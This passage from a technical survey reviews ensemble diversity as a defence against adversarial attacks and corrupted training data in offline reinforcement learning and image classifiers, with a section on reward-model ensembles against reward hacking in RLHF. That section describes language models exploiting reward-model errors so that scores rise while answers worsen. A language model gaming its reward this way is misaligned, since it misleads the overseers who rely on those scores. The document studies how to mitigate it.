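Pessimism matters most here, and it has to cover the states around the recorded ones. It helps partly by improving the policy's general performance. Without it, the policy scores 68.4 under random noise, compared with 94.1 for complete RORL. Removing it also makes the policy more vulnerable to the strongest attack, under which it keeps 32% of its random-noise score instead of 46%.

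On the halfcheetah, by contrast, smoothing accounts for the whole difference. Yang, Bai and colleagues set the weight of the pessimism term to zero there because the value estimates from ten critics were already conservative enough. RORL averaged 43.6 over the five attacks, against 41.1 for SAC-10 and 40.0 for EDAC.

They also tried adding both kinds of smoothing to EDAC. TRS had used smoothness in image ensembles to make differently directed gradients more useful. On the walker, the combination helped slightly at perturbations between 0.2 and 0.3 but made EDAC considerably worse overall. They took nearly all the settings from EDAC and RORL and did not tune the combination, so a better version may exist.

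RORL also had the advantage of training on perturbed states, with limits that Yang, Bai and colleagues chose separately for each robot, while EDAC and SAC-10 saw no perturbations in training. RORL's lead in these tests is therefore mainly evidence that training on perturbed states helps a policy withstand attack, and it doesn't show that diverse gradients make a policy more vulnerable.

### Corrupted records

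An attacker who can't reach a robot's sensors may still be able to edit its training data. Yang, Zhong and colleagues altered 30% of the records in datasets that contain a policy's training history up to a mediocre level of performance. They corrupted one part of each chosen record at a time: the state, the action, the reward or the next state. Corrupting the next state misrepresents the robot's dynamics by giving an action the wrong consequence.

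The random version added noise of up to one standard deviation to each component, or replaced the reward with a number between −30 and 30. The adversarial version first trained EDAC on clean records, then used 100 steps of projected gradient descent to find the alteration that most lowered the average value estimated by EDAC's critics. For rewards, it reversed the sign. Every policy was trained on the corrupted records and then tested in a clean simulator.

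The table compares EDAC with implicit Q-learning (IQL) and RIQL, a more robust version of IQL by Yang, Zhong and colleagues. Each score is the average of the published results for the three robots.

| Corrupted part | EDAC, random | EDAC, adversarial | IQL, random | IQL, adversarial | RIQL, random | RIQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 1.0 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.4 | 39.4 | 52.2 |
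| Action | 77.1 | 33.4 | 63.3 | 31.0 | 72.7 | 53.8 |
| Reward | 15.2 | 39.6 | 59.1 | 57.8 | 70.5 | 65.0 |
| Next state | 0.7 | 1.2 | 18.6 | 9.3 | 57.6 | 54.0 |

Random corruption reduced EDAC's performance by 68.5% on average. Its mean score was 23.5, about the same as the 23.7 for behaviour cloning, which only imitates the recorded actions. EDAC was very sensitive even when Yang, Zhong and colleagues corrupted only 10% of the states, rewards or next states. On datasets that mix mediocre and expert behaviour, EDAC averaged 19.4, compared with 69.3 for behaviour cloning.

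Random changes to the actions were the exception. EDAC still scored 100.8 on the hopper, the best of any method in that test and almost the same as on clean records. Adversarial changes of the same maximum size reduced its score to 25.7, so the random test was a poor guide to the worst case. For rewards, random changes did more harm than adversarial ones, probably because the random rewards were deliberately very large.

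The adversarial columns somewhat favour IQL and RIQL, because Yang, Zhong and colleagues computed the changes to states, actions and next states against EDAC, so the other methods faced only a transfer attack. The random columns don't have this bias, and EDAC also fails on corrupted states and next states there.

Taking the lowest estimate may contribute to these failures. Yang, Zhong and colleagues found that corrupted next states gave IQL's critics some extreme training targets. IQL normally uses the lower of two critics' estimates, which helped against most kinds of corruption, but with corrupted next states it did better with one critic. The lower estimate fed into later targets and pushed the next estimates down further, until the values became hugely negative. The same may happen in EDAC, which takes the minimum over a larger ensemble, but Yang and colleagues did not run this analysis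 on it.

RIQL uses a low quantile of the critics' estimates instead of the minimum. With five critics and a quantile of 0.25, for example, it uses the second-lowest estimate, so one critic whose estimate collapses can't lower the others' estimates. Its loss also gives extreme targets less influence.

How the policy learns also matters. IQL's policy imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those the critics rate highly, whereas EDAC's follows the critics' gradient toward actions that may not be in the records. When Yang, Zhong and colleagues made IQL's policy follow a critic's gradient, as EDAC's does, its score under mixed corruption fell almost to zero, well below that of plain imitation.

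EDAC relies on its critics to disagree about unfamiliar actions, but they all learn from the same corrupted records, so they can agree on a wrong value. Separate targets did not fix this. MSG, which gives each critic its own target, averaged only 17.0 under random corruption and 13.7 under adversarial corruption. Yang, Zhong and colleagues did not test EDAC without its penalty, so it is unclear from their results whether the penalty reduced these failures or made them worse.

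### When a language model exploits its reward model

Errors that every member shares can make an ensemble fail even without an attacker, as can happen with reward models for language models. A reward model is a network that scores answers, usually after learning from people's choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model is then trained to get high scores. Its answers improve at first, but with more training it starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and its answers get worse while the scores keep rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking.

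Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried the same remedy as SAC-N: train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously. They compared the mean score with two more conservative rules. For a prompt $q$, an answer $a$ and $k$ reward models $R_i$, the rules are

$$R_{\text{lowest}}(q,a) = \min_i R_i(q,a), \qquad R_{\text{penalised}}(q,a) = \bar R(q,a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[R_i(q,a)\big],$$

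where $\bar R$ is the mean.

Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all five give another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, because one model overrates it. The second has the higher minimum, 2.5 to 2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the second also has the higher penalised score, 2.5 to 1, because the variance of the first answer's scores is 4. But if all five models overrate the first answer and give it a 7, it scores higher on all three measures.

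Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled the training comparisons, and its scores later served as the measure of true quality. The ensemble's five members were much smaller, with 44 million parameters each in the main tests. They trained on identical data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

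They tested the ensembles with two optimisation methods. The first was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, with $n$ as high as 12,500. The second was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which they used to train the language model itself for 3,000 steps.

Under best-of-$n$ sampling, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Neither conservative rule led to overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

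Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Taking the lowest or penalised score reduced it but did not eliminate it. Both rules eliminated it once Coste and colleagues added a small penalty (weight 0.01) for drifting from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably limited how much the answers improved.

The reward models' disagreement during PPO helps explain the result. With noisy labels, the variance of the five scores grew about 2.5 times when the language model trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the penalised score. Training on the mean apparently led the language model to answers that some reward models overrated, and the variance penalty kept it away from them. Ensembles of four or five reward models gave most of the benefit.

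However, Coste and colleagues' design can't reveal biases that the small models share with the gold model, because the gold model defines what counts as a good answer.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared two kinds of reward-model ensemble, using them both to train language models and to choose among finished answers. In one kind, the members start from the same pretrained network and differ only in their fine-tuning seeds, as in Coste and colleagues' ensembles. In the other, each member starts from a separately pretrained network. The separately pretrained ensembles generalised better, and both kinds outperformed individual reward models.

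Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found several forms that persisted even in separately pretrained ensembles, because all the members made similar mistakes. They also found that training a language model against one reward model did not improve its score from another trained on the same data. So some errors differ between members, and those are the ones an ensemble can catch.

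An ensemble with closely related members can still be useful, and it needs fewer computing resources. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compares three separate reward models with a single network that has three final layers, each of which gives a score. In a PPO test with a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters, both ensembles reached similar gold scores, and the shared network avoided much of the decline that a single reward model caused. Its three scores come from the same internal features, so a flaw in those features affects all three scores. The test gives little evidence that the greater independence of separate models justified the extra resources, though it can't detect errors that the gold model shares.

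*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later attempts to make reward models more varied or more robust. Some researchers train a separate small set of added weights for each ensemble member. In one comparison, this worked better against reward hacking than giving each member a separate final layer. Others average the weights of models trained under different conditions, or route each answer to specialised parts of one network.

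None of the reward-model experiments described here penalises aligned gradients, so they don't test whether the penalty helps against reward hacking. The penalty would also need some adaptation because text, unlike images or robot actions, consists of separate tokens and can't change by a tiny amount. It would have to act on the numerical vectors that represent the tokens. Training against a reward model can also move a language model far from the answers the reward model learned from, and the penalty controls the gradients only near those answers.

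## Is there a proof or a controlled test that diversity raises worst-case robustness?

A diverse ensemble can beat a single model because it has more members or because its members had adversarial training. To measure what diversity adds, researchers need to compare ensembles of the same size, with the same adversarial training, that differ only in how alike their members are. Zhou and colleagues did this for routing and found that DivTrain brought no improvement. On CIFAR-10, adding TRS to an adversarially trained ensemble brought only a small improvement. Each of these tests covers a few attacks, whereas a proof could in principle cover all of them.

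### A vote among independent members

The simplest argument for diversity is a calculation about majority votes. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, study collections of models that do a task almost equally well but may reach their answers differently. One of their theorems concerns a vote among an odd number $k$ of such models. If an attack fools each model on at most a share $p$ of inputs, with $p$ below one half, and the failures are independent, then

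$$\Pr(\text{majority fooled}) \le \big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^k.$$

Suppose an attack fools each of five members on 30% of inputs. The exact probability that it fools at least three of them is

$$10(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + 5(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 \approx 0.163,$$

so the vote fails on about 16% of inputs, a little over half as often as one member. The theorem's bound is much looser for a small ensemble (65% here), but it shrinks exponentially as members are added. For 101 members it is 0.015%.

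In practice, members' failures tend to coincide. A second theorem allows any two members' failures to have a correlation of up to $\rho$. As the ensemble grows, this theorem's bound approaches

$$\frac{\rho\,p(1-p)}{\rho\,p(1-p) + (\tfrac12 - p)^2}.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the limit is 51%, which is worse than a single member's 30% failure rate. A real vote may do better, but even with unlimited members, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the correlation is below about 0.08.

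Worst-case robustness is a harder problem because both theorems describe an attack chosen in advance. A white-box attacker first examines all the members and searches for a perturbation that fools them together. If the attacker has 20 candidate perturbations for each image, and each fools each member independently with a probability of 30%, a single candidate defeats a five-member majority vote 16% of the time. An attacker who tries all 20 succeeds 97% of the time, compared with 99.9% against one member. The members still fail independently on any given candidate, but the search removes nearly all of the vote's advantage. DVERGE ensembles behaved similarly. Attacks on one member rarely fooled another, but an attack on the whole ensemble nearly always worked.

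Hsu and colleagues prove that two models' accuracies on the same attacked inputs cannot differ by more than the share of those inputs on which the models disagree. One model can therefore withstand an attack that fools another only if the two disagree, but disagreement doesn't ensure that either is right. The researchers do not claim that diversity protects against every adaptive attack.

Hsu and colleagues mostly test switching to another model after an attack rather than voting. In one experiment, they ran ten steps of projected gradient descent, at a limit of 8/255, against each of ten image classifiers that share most of their network. The attacked classifier's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 44.0%, and the other nine averaged 61.7%. They describe this as poor transfer, but the other classifiers lost about two-thirds as much accuracy as the attacked one.

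Another experiment tested decision trees with a joint attack, an exhaustive search for perturbations that would fool every selected tree at once. As the number of trees rose to ten, the attack did less damage to each. This is evidence that diverse trees share few weaknesses, but an attacker facing a vote has to fool only most of the trees, which is easier.

### Certificates instead of attacks

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes a model's answer to a particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack can't inflate it.

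One way to certify a vote is to certify its members separately. As *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) explains, a majority vote is robust on an input if most of its members are. Even this simple rule shows that diversity can help or hurt. Suppose each of three members has certificates for 60% of images:

- If they are the same images for every member, the vote also has certificates for 60%.
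- If two members cover each of 90% of the images and no member covers the rest, the vote has certificates for 90%.
- If all three cover the same 40% and each covers a different 20% alone, the vote has certificates for only 40%.

Other ways of combining members need their own proofs. A cascade runs its members in turn and returns the first certified answer. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal et al., 2022) shows that the cascade's certificates are unsound, because its answer can change within the certified radius. This can happen when an earlier member that certified no answer for the original image certifies one for the altered image, and that answer differs from the one the cascade first returned.

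*Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) presents RobBoost, which can weight members unequally to increase the margin that the ensemble can guarantee. On five small networks with the same architecture, trained on different subsets of the input features, the best weights were all close to one-fifth, and RobBoost did about as well as a plain average. Its gains come from giving better members more weight, not from training members to differ.

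### A condition on gradients and margins

The developers of TRS came closest to proving a result about gradient diversity. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, start from a member's margin, which is its confidence in the correct class minus its confidence in some wrong class. Let $\bar m$ be the members' average margin on an image and $\bar g$ the gradient of that average. If every member's confidences are $\beta$-smooth, an attacker who moves a distance $r$ can lower the average margin by at most $r\|\bar g\| + \beta r^2$. The ensemble is therefore robust within $r$ if, for every wrong class,

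$$\|\bar g\| \le \frac{\bar m}{r} - \beta r.$$

The ensemble cannot be robust if $\|\bar g\|$ exceeds $\bar m/r + \beta r$ for at least one wrong class. Between these two values, the theorem does not determine whether it is robust.

Suppose an ensemble has three members whose margin gradients each have length 1, the average margin is 0.4, the radius is 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$. The ensemble is certainly robust if the length of the average gradient, $\|\bar g\|$, is at most 0.75, and certainly not robust if it is above 0.85. The attack therefore succeeds if the three gradients are identical, because their average has length 1, but must fail if they are at right angles to each other, because their average then has length 0.58.

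The theorem compares only the length of the average gradient with the margin, although Yang and colleagues conclude that diverse gradients and large margins are necessary and sufficient for certified robustness. In the example, identical members would also meet the condition if their margin rose to 0.6 or their gradients were half as long.

The condition is of little direct use for ordinary networks because their $\beta$ is so large. Yang and colleagues therefore use randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability $p_A$, it holds within an L2 radius of

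$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is 0.64.

Averaging a model's confidences over the noise also limits $\beta$ to $2/\sigma^2$, which is still large. With that limit, the gradient condition can't certify a radius above $\sigma/\sqrt2$, because a margin cannot exceed 1. That is about 0.71 at $\sigma = 1$, the highest noise level in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. They used the smoothing formula to compute their certificates and the gradient condition to design a training method.

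### What the certified ensembles gained

That method, Diversity-Regularized Training (DRT), adds two terms to the loss. One rewards larger margins, and the other penalises the length of the sum of each pair of members' margin gradients. Like the smoothness penalty in TRS, this second term can fall without the members becoming more diverse. For example, two aligned gradients of length 1 have a sum of length 2. Turning them to right angles reduces this to 1.41, while halving both lengths without changing their directions reduces it to 1.

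The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for single networks and for three-network ensembles that average their members' confidences. Some members were trained only on noisy images, and others also had adversarial training.

| Training and model | Ordinary images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, single | 78.9 | 47.4 | 23.1 | 13.6 | 10.5 |
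| Noise, plain ensemble | 80.8 | 53.6 | 29.2 | 15.9 | 11.8 |
| Noise, DRT ensemble | 81.5 | 57.9 | 34.2 | 24.9 | 20.8 |
| Adversarial, single | 68.9 | 54.4 | 34.8 | 21.9 | 18.2 |
| Adversarial, plain ensemble | 71.8 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 24.2 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial, DRT ensemble | 72.6 | 60.2 | 39.5 | 30.3 | 24.1 |

These results separate the effects of ensemble size, adversarial training and the diversity method. At a radius of 1.5, adversarial training raised a single network's certified accuracy by 8.3 points. Expanding it to a three-member ensemble added 2.3 points, and DRT added 6.1 more. When the members had no adversarial training, DRT added 9.0 points.

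An L2 radius of 1.75 includes every change allowed by the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255 on these images. The best DRT ensemble is therefore guaranteed a robust accuracy of at least 24.1% at that limit, against 19.6% for the plain ensemble. **This is the strongest evidence that a method designed for diversity can raise worst-case robustness**, although the guarantee is far below the accuracy that the best adversarially trained models keep under AutoAttack.

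DRT slightly improved accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it lowered the adversarially trained ensemble's accuracy on ordinary images from 55.2% to 49.8%. The ensemble's certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 28.2% to 30.4% at a radius of 2.0 and did not change at 1.0.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from different gradient directions. Yang and colleagues removed each term in turn and found that the gradient term mattered more at large radii, but that term also shortens gradients. They also adapted GAL and adaptive diversity promoting to the same setting. At large radii, DRT's certified accuracy was 6 to 10 points higher than that of these two methods. On CIFAR-10, DRT beat a plain ensemble by about the same margin, so GAL's penalty, which acts only on angles, probably contributed little.

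### Averaging as variance reduction

Ensembles can also get larger certificates without a diversity penalty. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth et al., 2022) attributes this to lower variance. A single network's answer may change from one noisy copy of an image to the next. Averaging several networks' outputs reduces this variation, so the most common answer becomes more common and the certified radius grows. Running one network on more noisy copies helps much less, because it mainly gives a more precise estimate of the same probability.

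For linear models and two classes, this explanation agrees exactly with the gradient condition. Noise changes the average margin by $\bar g \cdot \varepsilon$, which has a standard deviation of $\sigma\|\bar g\|$. The probability of a correct answer is then $\Phi\big(\bar m/(\sigma\|\bar g\|)\big)$, and the smoothing formula gives a radius of

$$\frac{\bar m}{\|\bar g\|}.$$

The gradient condition gives the same radius when $\beta$ is zero. The correlation between two members' margins under noise also equals the cosine similarity of their gradients. Three members with equal margins and perpendicular gradients of equal length therefore have a radius 1.73 times that of three identical members.

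Under this explanation, the important factor is how members vary across the full set of noisy copies, over which short-range fluctuations in a gradient largely average out. The small gains from Yang and colleagues' plain ensembles suggest that separately trained networks vary in quite similar ways.

### Training for the worst margin

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, train directly for the worst case and use no measure of diversity. Boosting is a way of combining many classifiers into a stronger one. For a weighted vote, the margin is the share of the vote for the correct class minus the largest share for any wrong class. Zhang and colleagues look for the weights $Q$ that maximise the smallest margin over all training images and all permitted perturbations:

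$$\max_Q \min_{(x,y),\,\delta}\ \mathrm{margin}(Q, x+\delta, y).$$

Zhang and colleagues treat building a robust ensemble as a game. The attacker chooses a mixture of perturbed images, and the learner has to find a classifier that beats random guessing on that mixture by some fixed amount. They prove that if the learner can always do this, the best weighted vote classifies every training image correctly under every permitted perturbation. They also prove that no boosting method can guarantee this under a weaker condition.

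An ensemble can be robust even when none of its members is. Suppose an attacker can perturb an image in three ways, and the first perturbation fools only classifier A, the second only B, and the third only C. Each classifier has a worst-case accuracy of zero on this image, but a majority vote is always right. If the attacker chooses among the perturbations at random, with any probabilities, at least one has a probability of one-third or less, so the classifier it fools is right at least two-thirds of the time. An earlier boosting method by Abernethy and colleagues would offer no guarantee here, because it needs members that withstand every perturbation of an image.

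Complementary weaknesses can provably produce worst-case robustness, but the proof's condition must hold for every mixture of perturbations, which is far stronger than requiring low cosine similarity or low transfer between members. The guarantee also applies only to training images and to the best possible vote, and training neural networks may not find that vote.

A proof of this kind doesn't establish that a particular defence works. In an earlier case, Pinot and colleagues proved in 2020 that a diverse ensemble can be more robust than a single model, according to Zhang and colleagues, who then designed attacks that defeated the ensemble defence Pinot and colleagues had built.

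They report that their algorithm outperforms earlier ensembles and large single networks trained as a whole. The comparison with large networks is useful because an ensemble might otherwise perform better only because it has more parameters. However, the algorithm doesn't reward diversity for its own sake, so its success is evidence for training against the ensemble's worst margin. Some of the benefit may not require an ensemble, since a loss function derived from the same idea also improved adversarial training of existing models.

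### Diversity methods with adversarial training

*Learning from Peers* compares several diversity methods with its own proposal, collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT). All the ensembles in the table have three ResNet-20 members and use adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.031. "No added terms" means adversarial training against the ensemble's averaged output, without CEAT's extra loss terms.

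| Training | Ordinary images | 20-step projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive diversity promoting | 84.2 | 46.0 | 36.1 |
| GAL | 79.6 | 42.6 | 34.7 |
| TRS | 80.4 | 45.7 | 39.1 |
| DVERGE | 85.4 | 48.7 | 44.3 |
| No added terms | 85.5 | 56.4 | Not given |
| CEAT | 85.7 | 59.3 | 51.8 |

GAL was 13.8 points less accurate than the ensemble with no added terms under projected gradient descent, and 5.9 points less accurate on ordinary images. On these figures, the penalty did harm, but the comparison is not fully controlled. The GAL members shared one optimiser and trained for 150 passes through the data, while the members in the last two rows each had their own optimiser, of a different type, and trained for 120. DVERGE's training matched CEAT's more closely in these respects, but it used adversarial examples aimed at individual members.

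CEAT uses disagreement without trying to increase it. When it trains member A, it penalizes changes in A's output between the original and altered images. It gives this penalty more weight on images where members B and C differ in their confidence in the correct class. A's answer is most likely to decide the result on those images. If B's and C's confidences differ by 0.6, the weight is about 20 at the setting in the table, compared with 1 when they agree.

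Removing parts of the loss shows that the disagreement weighting contributes little. The penalty on changed outputs raised accuracy under attack from 56.4% to 59.7% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 85.5% to 83.1%. Weighting that penalty by disagreement raised accuracy under attack by another 0.7 points and recovered 0.9 points on ordinary images. When the loss also included a further term for ordinary images, the weighting added 0.8 points under attack. These results come without repeated training runs, so gains this small could be due to chance.

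The attacks were standard white-box attacks, none designed for CEAT or for ensembles. *MORA* had already shown that reweighting the members' gradients makes an attack stronger, so all the robust accuracies could be too high. The data also seem to contain errors. In a separate test, GAL has identical results on all five measures for an ensemble of three networks of different depths and an ensemble of four ResNet-20 networks. TRS's results also match across the two ensembles. Two real experiments would be very unlikely to match exactly.

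### Different weights were not enough for a driving camera

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also tests diversity against physical attacks, such as a printed patch on a stop sign that keeps a car's camera system from detecting the sign. Its defense uses a second network that turns random noise into small changes to a detector's weights. This network can produce a new group of detectors for every video frame, so an attacker can't easily know which detectors a patch will face.

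Training lowers the detectors' errors and penalises correlation between their weights. An earlier defence for laser sensors relied on differences in weights alone, but Wu and colleagues report that these do not protect cameras enough. They explain that attacks on laser sensors typically add a few false points and leave the vehicle's shape mostly intact, whereas a patch covers the visual features that a camera system needs. They therefore also give each detector its own random transformation of the image, so that the detectors respond differently to the same patch. This fits the earlier point that orthogonal weights do not guarantee different functions.

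Wu and colleagues test patches optimised against an undefended detector, and also consider an attacker who knows the whole defence except the random noise it uses at run time. The second attack is adaptive, but keeping the noise secret may provide some of the protection. AdROD reportedly outperforms five other defences. That result does not isolate the effect of diversity, because AdROD trains only on unaltered images and the comparison includes adversarial training and methods that remove patches.

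More flexible changes to the weights improved accuracy on ordinary images up to a point but reduced robustness, so Wu and colleagues accepted some loss of accuracy. Running more detectors also slows processing, from 66.9 frames per second with one detector to 5.4 with an ensemble of ten on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles. AdROD therefore has a mode that normally runs one detector and starts the ensemble only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. However, a patch that hides a sign from the first frame might never trigger the ensemble.
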